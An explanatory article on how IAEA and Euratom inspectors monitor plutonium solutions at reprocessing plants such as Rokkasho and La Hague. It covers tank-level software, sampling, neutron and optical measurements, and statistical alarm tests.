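By October 2014 the IAEA was already upgrading equipment at the plant, which had not yet entered commercial operation. Plenteda and colleagues describe new data-collection hardware for SMMS-1 and new operating software for the local cabinets. The upgrade added several levels of redundancy to make it less likely that one failed component would interrupt the record. An interruption can matter more than a small measurement error because someone could move a whole batch of solution while no data were coming in.

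The new software also lets staff calibrate the gauges in place, using a portable reference system. That should make it easier to check for drift without removing a gauge and leaving its tank unmonitored.

### The systems around it

SMMS covers only the liquid stages of the process. In all, Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. The following selection, from Ehinger and Johnson's inventory, runs from the arrival of the fuel to the finished powder:

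| Part of the plant | Equipment | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel pools | 12 cameras above the water, 6 below it, 16 radiation detectors | Fuel has arrived, and its transport casks leave empty |
| Route to the shears | 4 combined cameras and radiation detectors | Each fuel assembly goes on to the shear |
| Hulls | 3 neutron counters on each of two lines | Roughly how much plutonium leaves with the chopped-up tubes |
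| Tanks, columns and evaporators | SMMS-1 and SMMS-2 | Where solution is and when it moves |
| Sealed work boxes in the conversion plant | 142 neutron detectors | How much plutonium powder is in each box |
| Finished canisters | Neutron and gamma-ray detectors, a camera, and a scale accurate to within 0.042% | Each canister's identity, weight and plutonium content |

Inspectors can identify separate objects at either end of this chain, but in between they have to reconstruct the solution's route from tank readings. Plenteda and colleagues call SMMS one of the most important and complex of the plant's unattended systems.

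Rokkasho has so much equipment partly because it is in a remote part of Japan, far from the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson say this led the agency to favor systems that run without an inspector present. Reviewing the camera footage still takes a lot of time, even with improved software, and they suspect that more inventive automated systems could have replaced some of the cameras. They consider well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource.

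### Still waiting for full operation

Rokkasho was still unfinished in September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that its completion date had been postponed 27 times. SMMS has therefore never run at full commercial throughput.

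The Rokkasho plant will not run at full speed soon, because the operator plans to run it at only half the design rate in fiscal 2030. The commissioning tests established how accurate the best gauges are, but they could not show how well inspectors would handle signals from more than 90 vessels and extractors over many months at full speed.

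## How does software turn pressure readings into a record of transfers?

If the inspectors' computer at Rokkasho recorded the level, density, temperature, volume and mass of the liquid in each of 90 vessels every five minutes, it would collect about 130,000 numbers a day. Nearly all of them would show liquid standing still or moving as planned. Inspectors need a much shorter record, such as an entry showing that tank A sent 1,000 litres to tank B between 02:00 and 02:50, with a warning if the transfer doesn't fit with everything else they know. The Solution Monitoring Software (SMS) produces that kind of record automatically.

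### From readings to events

The software first smooths the fluctuations that bubbles cause, then converts the pressures into volumes and masses. For the major vessels, SMS also calculates flow rates.

Smoothing and storage can both lose information. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has written a similar program that keeps its readings in a commercial industrial database. Such databases save space by storing fewer readings while a signal is steady, or by storing a new value only when the signal leaves a set band. In the invented tank from earlier, with a cross-section of 2 square metres, a band of 5 mm corresponds to 10 litres, so the record would show no change from a slow loss until 10 litres had gone.

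Averaging also removes the rapid fluctuations that can reveal a blocked tube. *Advanced Solution Monitoring* (Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and Dzbikowicz, 2006) points out that pressures recorded at a high rate can give early warning of clogging, which is a good reason to keep some of the raw data.

The software then divides the record into events. The simplest scheme has two labels. *Solution monitoring*, a study based on simulated data from Rokkasho, counts a tank as in wait mode if its level readings change only through measurement error, and in transfer mode otherwise. In real tanks, the solution also cools, evaporates and gets stirred during waits, so a practical program needs more labels. A steady rise is a receipt and a steady fall is a shipment. Stirring shifts density and volume in opposite directions, as seen at Tokai. Sampling removes very little liquid, so the software may have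 to infer it from the point in the cycle or from the operator's schedule.

The software could also work without events, by measuring the flow into and out of each tank and calculating a balance every few minutes. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) lists the drawbacks of this approach: flow rates are hard to measure, readings are unstable while a tank's contents are changing quickly, and an error in one balance carries over into the next. Marking events also produces fewer results to check. In the paper's example of a tank that fills, waits and empties, it produces five, whereas the fixed schedule produces one for every time step.

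### Finding the start and the end

Suppose a pump draws 20 litres a minute from the invented tank, and the level falls by 1 cm a minute. Between two readings taken 30 seconds apart, the pressure in the deep tube drops by about 64 Pa, which is easy to detect. If the pump draws only half a litre a minute, the drop between readings is 1.6 Pa, too small to distinguish from noise. After an hour the level is 15 mm lower, which is easy to see, but by then it is difficult to tell when the pumping began. Software that examines longer stretches of data can detect slower changes, but it is less precise about when they started.

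Burr, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Signal estimation and change detection in tank data for nuclear safeguards*, tried several ways of marking events on real and simulated tank data. The simplest was to subtract each reading from the next. The most effective was to smooth the data to locate the changes roughly, then fit straight lines that meet at a kink, moving the kink to wherever the lines fit best. Searching for one kink at a time worked better than searching for all of them together. The software can also wait a little before marking an event, so that it can use readings from both before and after it.

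Smoothing rounds off the corners in the data, where transfers start and stop, so it is not enough on its own. In *Signal Estimation Using Wavelet Analysis of Solution Monitoring Data for Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr and Longo (2013) tested several methods on simulated data. When they replaced each reading with a weighted average of its neighbours, the error was nearly 12 times as large near the corners as elsewhere. When they fitted straight lines instead, it was about twice as large. But in another simulated series, one version of the straight-line method did worse near the corners than any other method they tried, so it seems unsafe to apply one method to every tank in a plant.

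### What a late mark costs

Suppose a pump takes 50 minutes to move 1,000 litres. If the software marks the start two minutes late, 40 litres have already left, and it records a shipment of 960 litres. If the solution contains 50 g of plutonium per litre, the record omits 2 kg of plutonium, although all of it is in the receiving tank.

The maximum error depends on the interval between readings. If the software marks the start at the first reading that shows movement, it could miss almost 100 litres, or a tenth of the transfer, with readings five minutes apart. With one reading a minute, it could miss up to 20 litres, and with one every 30 seconds, as in Tokai's 1999 system, up to 10 litres.

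When a tank's level is steady before and after a transfer, the software can simply compare a reading from well before the start with one from well after the end. Marking the start too early or the end too late does no harm, because no solution enters or leaves the tank in the extra minutes.

A tank that feeds the extraction columns has no such steady readings, because solution flows out of it continuously, even during a refill. Suppose it receives the same 1,000 litres in 50 minutes while the columns draw 4 litres a minute. Its volume rises by only 800 litres, so the software has to add back the 200 litres that flowed out. The table compares the errors in the recorded receipt for the two kinds of tank.

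| Problem | Tank at rest before and after | Tank feeding the columns |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks the start 3 minutes late | 60 litres too low | 60 litres too low |
| Software takes the peak from a reading 3 minutes after filling stops, but adds back only 50 minutes of outflow | No error | 12 litres too low |
| Columns draw 5 litres a minute during filling instead of the assumed 4 | Does not arise | 50 litres too low |

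Better marks or more frequent readings can fix the first two problems. The last is harder to fix because the level in the tank shows only the difference between what arrived and what left. The software can estimate the outflow from the slope just before and just after filling, but it has to assume that the outflow stayed the same during filling.

In a simulation by Burr and colleagues, flows in one tank changed between the recorded times, which produced apparent imbalances of −1% to 2% even before the simulation included any measurement error. An imbalance of 2% is forty times the ±0.05% volume uncertainty of Rokkasho's best instruments, so a more accurate gauge would do little good for a tank with changing flows unless the timing improved too.

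### Two checks and a declaration

SMS tests the events it finds in two ways, which Ehinger and Johnson call auto-correlation and cross-correlation. Auto-correlation compares a tank's readings with its reference signature, the normal pattern of those readings over one cycle. For example, a tank might fill in an hour, stand while the operator stirs and samples the solution, and empty in three portions. The software raises an alarm if an event departs from that pattern. In cross-correlation, the software calculates how much solution left the sending tank and how much reached the receiving tank, and checks whether the amounts agree.

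Both checks are necessary. If somebody drew 40 litres out of a waiting tank into an unmonitored vessel, there would be no receipt to compare with the loss, but the tank's readings would fall when they should be flat. If somebody tapped the pipe during an ordinary transfer, the sender would empty as usual and the receiver would fill almost as usual, so the loss would show up mainly as a difference between the two amounts.

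A loss from a waiting tank is much easier to detect than a loss during a transfer. As Burr and colleagues explain, detecting it means comparing two readings of the same tank, so systematic errors largely cancel. If a poor calibration curve makes the tank read 6 litres too high both before and after the loss, the measured change is still right. A transfer involves two tanks with separate calibration curves, whose errors may not cancel.

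The signature check also depends on the operator having a routine. Ehinger and Johnson conclude from Tokai that the operator should establish standard procedures that pattern-recognition software can follow. If staff handle every batch differently, inspectors must either accept frequent alarms or loosen the tolerances until the check is of little use.

Inspectors must then compare the record with the operator's declaration, since an undeclared transfer can look normal and balance perfectly. This comparison requires more than totals, so Ehinger and Johnson want the declaration to include schedules and relevant operating information, which would let a computer flag discrepancies and changes of plan. They also say that the operator should not normally see the inspectors' data before submitting the declaration, because the operator could adjust its figures to match.

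### One day in two tanks

A worked example shows how the checks fit together. Tanks A and B both have a cross-section of 2 square metres. At midnight, tank A holds 3,200 litres of solution at 40 °C with a density of 1.3 kg per litre. The operator has declared that it will pump 1,000 litres to tank B at 02:00, 10:00 and 18:00. Tank B is kept at 30 °C, starts with 200 litres, and sends each portion onward before the next one arrives. For each transfer, the software calculates:

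| Start | Leaves A | Arrives in B | Volume difference | Mass difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 1,000 litres, 1,300 kg | 990 litres, 1,296 kg | 10 litres | 4 kg |
| 10:00 | 1,000 litres, 1,300 kg | 995 litres, 1,303 kg | 5 litres | −3 kg |
| 18:00 | 1,000 litres, 1,300 kg | 954 litres, 1,249 kg | 46 litres | 51 kg |

In the first two transfers, the volumes are slightly lower on arrival, mostly because the solution shrinks by about 7 litres as it cools by ten degrees. The masses, which cooling does not affect, agree to within a few kilograms. Real transfers are usually messier.

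In the evening transfer, tank A emptied at its normal rate for the normal 50 minutes, at the time the operator had declared, so both the signature and the declaration look fine. But 51 kg of solution, or about 39 litres, did not show up in tank B. If the solution contained 50 g of plutonium per litre, roughly 2 kg of plutonium would be missing, a quarter of a significant quantity.

Before suspecting a diversion, the inspector has several ordinary explanations to test:

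- **The end mark is too early.** Thirty-nine litres is about two minutes of pumping. If the graph for tank B continues to rise after the mark, the software simply stopped counting too soon.
- **The liquid is in the pipe.** A pipe 20 m long and 5 cm across holds 39 litres. If the operator usually drains it but didn't this time, the next transfer should bring a surplus of about 51 kg.
- **A dip tube was partly blocked.** A blockage that added 250 Pa to the deep tube in tank B, then cleared during filling, would make the gain look 51 kg too small. The tank's apparent mass would have crept up by the same amount beforehand, while nothing was arriving.
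- **Some of the solution went elsewhere.** If a valve was open to another tank, that tank should have gained about 39 litres at the same time.

Evaporation is a poor explanation here. More than a kilogram of water would have had to evaporate every minute from solution well below boiling, and the remaining liquid would have become denser.

Suppose that at 02:00 the next morning tank A, refilled overnight, sends another 1,300 kg and tank B gains 1,350 kg. Liquid left in the pipe would explain both the earlier shortfall and this 50 kg surplus, so the inspector can probably close the alarm. If no surplus arrives and none of the other explanations fits, the inspector has to ask the operator what happened at 18:00, a far more useful question than why the annual accounts are 2 kg short.

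### The program at La Hague

The Joint Research Centre wrote its program, Data Analysis and Interpretation (DAI), for use at the La Hague plant in France by Euratom, which inspects civilian nuclear material in the European Union. *Monitoring of Nuclear Material Movements at a Reprocessing Plant*, by Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and Dzbikowicz, describes two production lines there, each handling about 800 kg of plutonium a month. Inspectors could measure that flow with an error below 1%, or less than 8 kg, but they could not tell from a discrepancy in the monthly figures where or when something had gone wrong.

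DAI treats a tank's signal as a sequence of simple shapes, mainly filling, emptying, and a plateau in between. The developers chose this approach because tank cycles repeat but are never identical. One batch may wait an hour longer than the last, so a fixed template would soon stop fitting the graph, although the shapes would still come in the right order. The plant model can also allow for alternatives. *Auditing of Batch Processes* (Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which a tank may fill in one, two or three steps, and all three versions count as normal.

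To recognise a shape, the program slides a window of fixed length along the readings and calculates the average slope inside it. Each shape has an expected slope and an allowed range around it, which the developers call a cone. Suppose the window is five minutes long, tank A normally empties at 1 cm a minute, and the program accepts anything from 0.8 to 1.2 cm a minute. When pumping begins, the window still contains some flat readings, so the average reaches 0.8 cm a minute only when four of the five minutes are falling. By then, the middle of the window is a minute and a half past the true start. If the program marked the start there, it would miss the first 30 litres of the transfer.

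The program therefore tries again with the left edge of the window on each of the preceding readings. In this example, it could now place the start up to a minute early, which is harmless if the tank was at rest. A wider cone works better with a noisy signal but makes the times less accurate. For example, if the program accepted slopes from 0.5 to 1.5 cm, the start could be two and a half minutes early.

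Once DAI has found the shapes, it checks whether the sequence is complete and whether connected tanks agree. Suppose three feeding tanks fill an accountability tank in turn. Each expected shape starts as "passive" and becomes "ready" when it could come next in the model. It becomes "active" when the signal starts to change in the right way, sometimes after a "checking" stage, and "completed" when it ends. If the emptying shape is active for the second feeding tank, the filling shape should be active for the accountability tank. The program then compares the mass that left the feeding tank with the mass that reached the accountability tank, allowing for any difference in temperature. A missing step, a repeated step or an unfinished cycle triggers an alarm.

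The same method works on other signals. At La Hague, Euratom also uses it to follow fuel assemblies by their neutron and gamma radiation as they move from the storage pool to a measuring pit and then into the channel leading to the shear. Janssens-Maenhout and colleagues give two examples of anomalies. In one, the staff measured an assembly twice before sending it on. In the other, an assembly went to the pit and back to the pool without being chopped. Both break the expected sequence but don't necessarily mean that anyone did anything wrong.

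Experience with real plants showed that a straight-line shape fits siphon transfers badly and gets their start time wrong. A pump moves liquid at a fairly steady rate, but the flow through a siphon changes as the levels in the two tanks change. By 2006 the developers had added a separate shape for siphons, which calculates the expected flow rate from the pipe's length, diameter and friction and the height difference between the tanks. They tested it successfully on data from TETRA, a Japanese demonstration facility at Tokai. They were still working on shapes for air-driven transfers, for stirring, and for telling evaporation from other losses.

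By then Euratom's inspectors were using DAI on both lines at La Hague and had asked for a similar tool at Sellafield in Britain. The IAEA had selected DAI for Tokai and was interested in using it at Rokkasho.

### What the inspector still has to judge

When DAI raises an alarm, it stops analysing that cycle and resumes at a synchronisation point in the model. It lists the procedural errors or broken limits that might explain the alarm, and the inspector decides which one happened. Janssens-Maenhout and colleagues describe this as deliberate, because the responsibility belongs to the inspector. The inspector may also have to go through the rest of the interrupted cycle by eye. For this reason, Ehinger and Johnson recommend that such systems let inspectors "drill down" from a summary to the underlying data.

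People also have to decide, before any alarm occurs, how wide to make each cone, how long to make each plateau and how large a mismatch between two tanks to accept. The developers of DAI found that the width of the cone affected how well it recognized shapes, and that oscillations from stirring could disrupt this recognition. They built a module to set the parameters automatically, but users still had to adjust them. If a tolerance is too wide, the software can miss a real discrepancy without anyone noticing.

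Some anomalies at La Hague needed a deeper diagnosis than DAI was designed to give. Janssens-Maenhout and colleagues considered these rare enough to neglect. That is reasonable for a tool meant to follow routine production, but somewhat worrying for one meant to catch diversion, since a diversion would presumably also be rare.

A careful diverter might not trigger an alarm. Burr and colleagues describe someone who removes solution from a waiting tank and replaces it with the same volume of another liquid of the same density. Every pressure would return to its old value, the tank would match its signature, and the next transfer would balance, so only a plutonium measurement could reveal the swap.

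## How do tank readings fit with sampling and plutonium accounts?

Tank readings give the amount of solution, but the accounts need the mass of plutonium in each vessel:

plutonium in the tank = volume of solution × plutonium per litre

The volume comes from the dip tubes, and the plutonium concentration normally comes from a laboratory sample. Density gives some indication of the concentration, because dissolved plutonium makes the solution denser, but uranium and acid do too, so many different mixtures have the same density.

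Concentration is also usually measured less accurately than volume. In the earlier example of an input tank, a volume error of 0.05% corresponded to 25 g of plutonium. In *Cost Effective Process Monitoring using UV-VIS-NIR Spectroscopy*, Cipiti, McDaniel and colleagues assume that a quick X-ray measurement of the input solution has a random error of 0.8% and a systematic error of 0.5%. For a batch containing 50 kg of plutonium, those errors are 400 g and 250 g.

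Mass spectrometry is more accurate, with errors of about 0.2% of each kind. The analyst adds a known amount of a particular plutonium isotope to the sample and calculates the concentration from the change in the isotope ratios. This takes the analyst about four hours per sample, compared with 20 minutes for the X-ray method. Even with mass spectrometry, the error in the concentration is four times the error in the volume, so a better pressure gauge would hardly improve the plutonium figure.

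### Taking stock of a running plant

Once a year, the operator drains as much material as possible into the accountability tanks, where it can measure the material well. It cannot do this every few days without losing much of its production, so for near-real-time accountancy it has to measure the inventory while solution is still flowing.

Rokkasho's safeguards plan has a monthly interim inventory and shorter ones about every ten days. Ehinger and Johnson explain that the IAEA added the shorter inventories because the plant's sampling system is limited, and more frequent inventories need fewer samples each time. According to Cipiti and colleagues, inspectors choose at random from roughly twenty sampling points.

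Every figure in a balance must refer to the same moment, which the operator declares as the cut-off time. In the model plant of Burr and colleagues, which handles 53 kg of plutonium a day, about 2.2 kg passes through each hour. If staff measured one tank at noon and the next tank downstream at one o'clock, they could count that 2.2 kg twice. If they measured the downstream tank first, they could miss it, and more than a quarter of a significant quantity would appear to be missing.

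Computers can record the levels in all the tanks at the cut-off time, but samples take longer, despite extensive planning and simulation by Rokkasho's operator. The operator also has to declare its inventory almost immediately, using process-control data if necessary.

The operator has to estimate the material in pipes, pumps, columns and evaporators from flow rates and equipment design, or from readings in connected vessels. At Rokkasho, the operator built a scale model of the plutonium evaporator to develop the formulas for these estimates, as it had for the extraction columns. It also schedules the cut-off for a time when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can check.

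Cipiti and colleagues assume an error of 3% for the columns. If the columns held 20 kg, the error would be 600 g. Part of it would cancel, because a formula that always gives a result 3% too high would inflate both the opening and closing inventories. But the formula is based on how the columns normally behave, so it is least reliable when someone runs them abnormally.

Researchers began studying near-real-time accountancy at Tokai in 1978, but it did not come into use there until 1991. Inspectors found the software hard to use, and the operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors. Frey, Bakel and colleagues conclude in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* that even the most optimistic version of near-real-time accountancy has a low probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg at a plant like Rokkasho.

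### From one sample to the next

Between samples, inspectors can use the tank readings to update their estimate of how much plutonium a tank holds. Suppose they sample a tank on Monday and find 50 g of plutonium per litre. Later in the week, some solution leaves the tank and some arrives from another tank, which inspectors have sampled at 40 g per litre. The cut-off is on Friday, and there is no time for a new sample.

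| Event | Volume afterwards | Plutonium | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: sample taken | 2,000 litres | 100 kg | 50.0 g per litre |
| Wednesday: 600 litres shipped | 1,400 litres | 70 kg | 50.0 g per litre |
| Thursday: 500 litres received | 1,900 litres | 90 kg | 47.4 g per litre |
| By Friday: 10 litres of water evaporated | 1,890 litres | 90 kg | 47.6 g per litre |

Friday's figure of 90 kg is inferred from two old samples and a continuous record of volume. Safeguards specialists call this maintaining "continuity of knowledge", and Ehinger and Johnson report that Tokai's monitoring system was useful for it during inventories. If the record had a gap on Thursday night, the inspectors would have much less reason to trust the result.

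Each step adds some error. If the receipt was really 495 litres, the tank holds 0.2 kg less plutonium than the table shows. After enough transfers, the inspectors need a fresh sample.

Inspectors also need a sample to catch the swap described earlier, in which someone replaces solution with another liquid of the same density. If the swap removed 8 kg of plutonium, the calculation would still give 90 kg, but a sample would show about 43.4 g per litre instead of 47.6. That difference of nearly 9% is far larger than the laboratory's error.

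The threat of a sample is therefore useful even when inspectors don't take one, provided the operator can't predict which tank they will choose and when. But Ehinger and Johnson say that sampling at Rokkasho needs a lot of advance planning, which they call a "definite handicap" for random checks at short notice. The IAEA and Japan do share a laboratory at the site, so inspectors can get results without sending every sample to Austria.

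Inspectors can also draw up a "bulk" balance, which tracks the solution and ignores its plutonium content. In *New Approaches in Process Monitoring for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, Cipiti and Shoman describe calculating this balance from level readings and comparing it with the ordinary plutonium accounts. If plutonium seems to be missing but the solution balances, inspectors might suspect a bad sample, a wrong concentration or a swap of solutions, and could spend less time looking for a leak.

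### How monitoring could sharpen the annual balance

Research at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested in the 1990s that the standard deviation of the annual plutonium balance could be reduced from about 17 kg to about 4 kg. *Solution monitoring*, the study based on simulated Rokkasho data, explains the method and what it requires.

The idea is to use repeated transfers to find and remove systematic errors in the volume measurements. Suppose an error in the calibration curve makes the receiving tank read 2 litres low on every 1,000-litre transfer. At 50 g of plutonium per litre, 100 g would seem to be missing after one transfer, and 16 kg after 160 transfers, roughly a year's worth.

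Random errors also make the difference between the two tanks vary by about 2 litres from one transfer to the next. Averaging 20 transfers reduces that scatter to 2/√20, or 0.45 litres, which is enough to reveal the 2-litre bias. The inspectors can then correct for it. Over the next 160 transfers, the remaining uncertainty is a little under 4 kg. (These numbers are invented to resemble the Los Alamos result, whose actual calculation covered more than two tanks.)

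The method works only if inspectors know that nobody took anything during the transfers used for the correction. The study gives 20 transfers as an example of a reasonable number. If a diverter had removed 2 litres during each of them, the inspectors would mistake the theft for a calibration error and correct for it from then on. They would need some independent assurance that this had not happened, which they could perhaps get by using transfers they had watched during commissioning.

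The random errors must also be fairly small. If the amount of liquid left in the pipe varies so much that the scatter is 8 litres instead of 2, twenty transfers determine the bias only to within 1.8 litres, and the uncertainty over the following year is about 15 kg, hardly better than before. Inspectors would need about 320 loss-free transfers, or two years' worth, to match the earlier result. The Los Alamos researchers acknowledged that varying pipe contents weaken the method, but still expected it to improve the detection of abrupt losses, and possibly of slow ones.

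The approach was tested on a three-tank system and a more realistic fifteen-tank system. In both, volume and mass were monitored separately, during waits and during transfers.

A better volume measurement also doesn't reduce an error in the concentration. If the laboratory's result for the input were always 0.2% too high, the error over 8 tonnes would be 16 kg, unless the same error at the output cancelled it. So the 4 kg figure is best read as what monitoring might achieve in favourable conditions.

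### Counting neutrons from purified solution

With a detector that measured plutonium inside the tank, inspectors could skip much of this reasoning. Some plutonium isotopes occasionally split on their own and release several neutrons at nearly the same time. Most other neutrons from a purified plutonium solution arrive singly. A coincidence counter picks out the neutrons that arrive together, and inspectors can calculate the amount of plutonium from how often these groups occur.

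The Japan Atomic Energy Agency and Rokkasho's operator, with help from Los Alamos, developed a neutron-counting system for ring-shaped tanks of purified plutonium solution. *Feasibility Study of Technology for Pu Solution Monitoring including FP* (Mukai, Nakamura and colleagues, 2016) reports a total uncertainty below 6%. The counter mainly detects neutrons from plutonium-240, which emits about 1,000 per second per gram, while plutonium-239 emits almost none. Inspectors therefore also need to know the mix of isotopes.

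In a tank holding 100 kg of plutonium, the system's 6% uncertainty is 6 kg. That is too large for closing an annual balance, and only slightly smaller than a swap of 8 kg. But the system could reveal that half the plutonium had been replaced, which the dip tubes might miss completely. Mukai and colleagues present it as suitable for "partial defect verification", a check that a substantial part of the declared material is not missing.

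Neutron counting is much more accurate on small samples in a controlled setting. After JAEA improved the shielding around a sample counter at Tokai, two of three analysis methods reached an uncertainty of 1% in one hour. That could save laboratory time, but someone still has to draw the sample.

### Curium in the waste tanks

Before purification, plutonium is mixed with the fission products that make spent fuel so radioactive. From 2015 to 2017, JAEA worked with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, to test whether detectors could monitor plutonium in that mixture, using the tanks of highly radioactive liquid waste at Tokai. The plutonium in this waste is dilute, but based on laboratory results, one tank held about 27 kg of it in about 77,000 litres, which is more than three significant quantities.

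The researchers first measured how much radiation the detectors would be exposed to. In January 2017 they lowered an ionisation chamber, a simple radiation gauge, through guide tubes into the concrete cell. *Feasibility Study of Advanced Measurement Technology for Solution Monitoring at Reprocessing Plant* (Nakamura, Tomikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports a dose rate of about 20 sieverts an hour beside the tank. A person there would probably receive a fatal dose within a quarter of an hour. The team then built neutron detectors for these conditions, took measurements around several tanks, and compared the results with laboratory samples and computer simulations.

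The detectors worked, but about 99.9% of the neutrons came from curium, another heavy element in spent fuel, and only about 0.1% came from plutonium. Sekine, Matsuki and colleagues (2020), in *Final Report on Feasibility Study of Pu Monitoring and Solution Measurement*, found that neutron counts from different tanks matched the tanks' curium content to within about 10%. To calculate the amount of plutonium from these counts, an inspector has to know the ratio of plutonium to curium.

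The ratio of plutonium to curium varied between tanks. In one tank, the laboratory found 356 mg of plutonium per litre. Another had 39% as much curium per litre, so the same ratio would predict about 139 mg of plutonium. The laboratory found 110 mg, making the prediction about a quarter too high. Sekine and colleagues conclude that different tanks will probably need different calibration curves. They also warn that much of the plutonium settles into sludge, making representative samples hard to get.

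One of their simulations shows a more basic problem for safeguards. When they changed the plutonium concentration and kept curium constant, the neutron count barely moved. If somebody pumped out ordinary waste solution, the count would fall because the curium would leave with the plutonium, but it would barely change if somebody chemically removed the plutonium and left the curium behind. Inspectors have to take chemical removal seriously because the plant is designed to separate plutonium from everything else.

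The gamma-ray readings gave some information about operations, such as when pulses of air were stirring the waste and when sludge was moving. The team considered plutonium monitoring feasible but said it still needed a proper uncertainty estimate and a prototype tested in an input accountability tank or an extraction cycle.

### Light instead of mass spectrometry

Dissolved plutonium absorbs particular wavelengths of visible and near-infrared light. A spectrometer can measure how much light gets through a solution and calculate the concentration in seconds. Optical fibres can carry the light into a shielded cell and back, leaving the electronics outside.

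The method had an error of 1.7% for plutonium in mixed solutions. Cipiti and colleagues thought better equipment could reduce this to about 1%, still five times the error they assumed for mass spectrometry. They simulated a reprocessing plant loosely based on Rokkasho, closed its plutonium balance every ten days, and ran each diversion scenario 100 times.

Replacing mass spectrometry in all the internal tanks made the balance too uncertain and reduced the chance of detecting a diversion by an unacceptable amount, but replacing it only in tanks with little plutonium made no noticeable difference. Raising the error from 0.2% to 1% adds 800 g of uncertainty in a tank with 100 kg of plutonium, but less than a gram in a tank with 100 g.

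About half the sampling points were in low-plutonium tanks, so the method could replace roughly ten laboratory analyses a month. This would cut the estimated annual cost from about $50,000 to $6,000, and the savings would pay for the instrument in four to five years. This version still relied on samples taken to a laboratory, so it would save work but would not give inspectors a continuous plutonium reading.

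In *On-Line Monitoring for Process Control and Safeguarding of Radiochemical Streams*, Bryan, Levitskaia and Casella (2014) tested continuous monitoring by diverting part of the feed during a solvent-extraction experiment while spectrometers measured the liquid entering and leaving. The spectrometers' estimate of the missing amount agreed closely with the amount removed. The result is encouraging because the diversion was real, but an extraction experiment is much easier to control than a commercial plant.

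### Looking for an unfamiliar gamma spectrum

Inspectors could also skip measuring plutonium and check only whether the solution looks normal. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a change in the chemistry of a process step can change the solution's gamma-ray spectrum. The Multi-Isotope Process Monitor compares new spectra with those from normal operation, using principal component analysis to reduce hundreds of energy readings to a few patterns that account for most of the variation.

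Coble and Meier (2019), in *Monitoring Aqueous Reprocessing Systems for Detection of Facility Misuse*, applied the method to gamma spectra from H-Canyon, a working US government reprocessing plant in South Carolina, and used it to detect hypothetical diversions. Inspectors would use an alarm from such a monitor to decide where to take a sample, then analyze the sample to determine how much plutonium was there.

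### What has reached the plants

At Rokkasho, inspectors have the tank gauges, the sampling system, the shared laboratory and neutron detectors on the extraction equipment. The coincidence counter for purified solution reached the stage of a working system. Optical spectroscopy, the gamma-spectrum method and the monitoring of plutonium among fission products were still being studied and tested in the work described here.

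*At-Line Process Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (Launiere and Breshears, 2021) reports that the IAEA continued to ask for new technology. The paper proposes automating sampling and analysis beside the process, as other industries do. This would speed up the existing method and might be easier to introduce than a detector that has to keep working next to a tank of fission products.

Tokai's operator has been cleaning out its closed plant, and in February 2024 it finished flushing the remaining nuclear material from the main process. According to Yamamoto, Horigome and colleagues, staff determined how much uranium and plutonium the solutions contained by taking samples and analysing them in the laboratory, using mass spectrometry and weighing.

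## How likely is it that missing solution would be noticed?

Inspectors cannot sample every tank every day, so most of the time they rely on tank readings to show whether solution has gone missing. The readings never agree perfectly, even when nothing is wrong, so inspectors need a rule for how large a discrepancy must be to trigger an alarm.

While a tank is in wait mode, neither receiving nor shipping solution, its volume and mass should not change. When one tank ships to another, the transfer difference (the measured amount shipped minus the measured amount received) should be zero. If nothing is missing, the wait-mode change and the transfer difference should each average zero over many events, after correction for any known bias. Individual results scatter around zero, so inspectors can set the alarm threshold at a multiple of the standard deviation, σ, of past results.

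In 2012, inspectors were still judging subjectively whether a difference was significant. With a numerical threshold, anyone can calculate how often inspectors will raise a false alarm and how often they will miss a real loss.

### One large loss or several small ones

Suppose tank A sends 1,000 litres at a time to tank B, and the transfer differences have a standard deviation (σ) of 10 litres. The inspectors set the threshold at 3σ, or 30 litres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 transfers with nothing missing will show a difference above the threshold.

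A sudden loss of 50 litres would raise an alarm about 98% of the time, but a loss of 15 litres would do so only 7% of the time. If 15 litres went missing from each of seven transfers, the chance of at least one alarm would be only 38%, even though the total loss of 105 litres would be obvious in a single transfer.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is better at finding small repeated losses because it keeps a running total. After each transfer, the software calculates:

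new total = previous total + latest difference − allowance

If the result is negative, the software resets it to zero. The allowance keeps chance errors from building up, and a common choice is half of σ, here 5 litres. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a set line, here 40 litres. In this invented example, 15 litres go missing from every transfer from the fourth onward:

| Transfer | Difference (litres) | Running total | Running total with no loss |
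|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | 28 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 20 | 39 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 43 (alarm) | 0 |
| 9 | 27 | 65 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 0 |

At the fifth transfer, for example, the total is 7 + 26 − 5 = 28. No single difference reaches 30 litres, so the simple threshold never raises an alarm. The CUSUM raises one at the eighth transfer, when 75 litres are missing. The total was last zero after the third transfer, so the inspectors can estimate when the loss began.

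On average, the CUSUM would take about five transfers to detect a loss of this size, compared with about fifteen for the simple threshold. A small part of this advantage comes from a higher false alarm rate. With these settings, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about every 340 transfers, compared with about every 740 for the simple threshold. Raising the CUSUM's alarm line to 48 litres would make the two rates roughly equal and delay detection by less than one transfer.

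### Testing mass and volume together

Each event gives the inspectors a change in volume and a change in mass, and they can learn from how the two vary together. Suppose transfer differences have a σ of 10 litres for volume and 13 kg for mass, with a correlation of 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A transfer that is 10 litres short but 13 kg over would be very strange, even though each difference is only one σ from zero, while a transfer short by both amounts would be ordinary.

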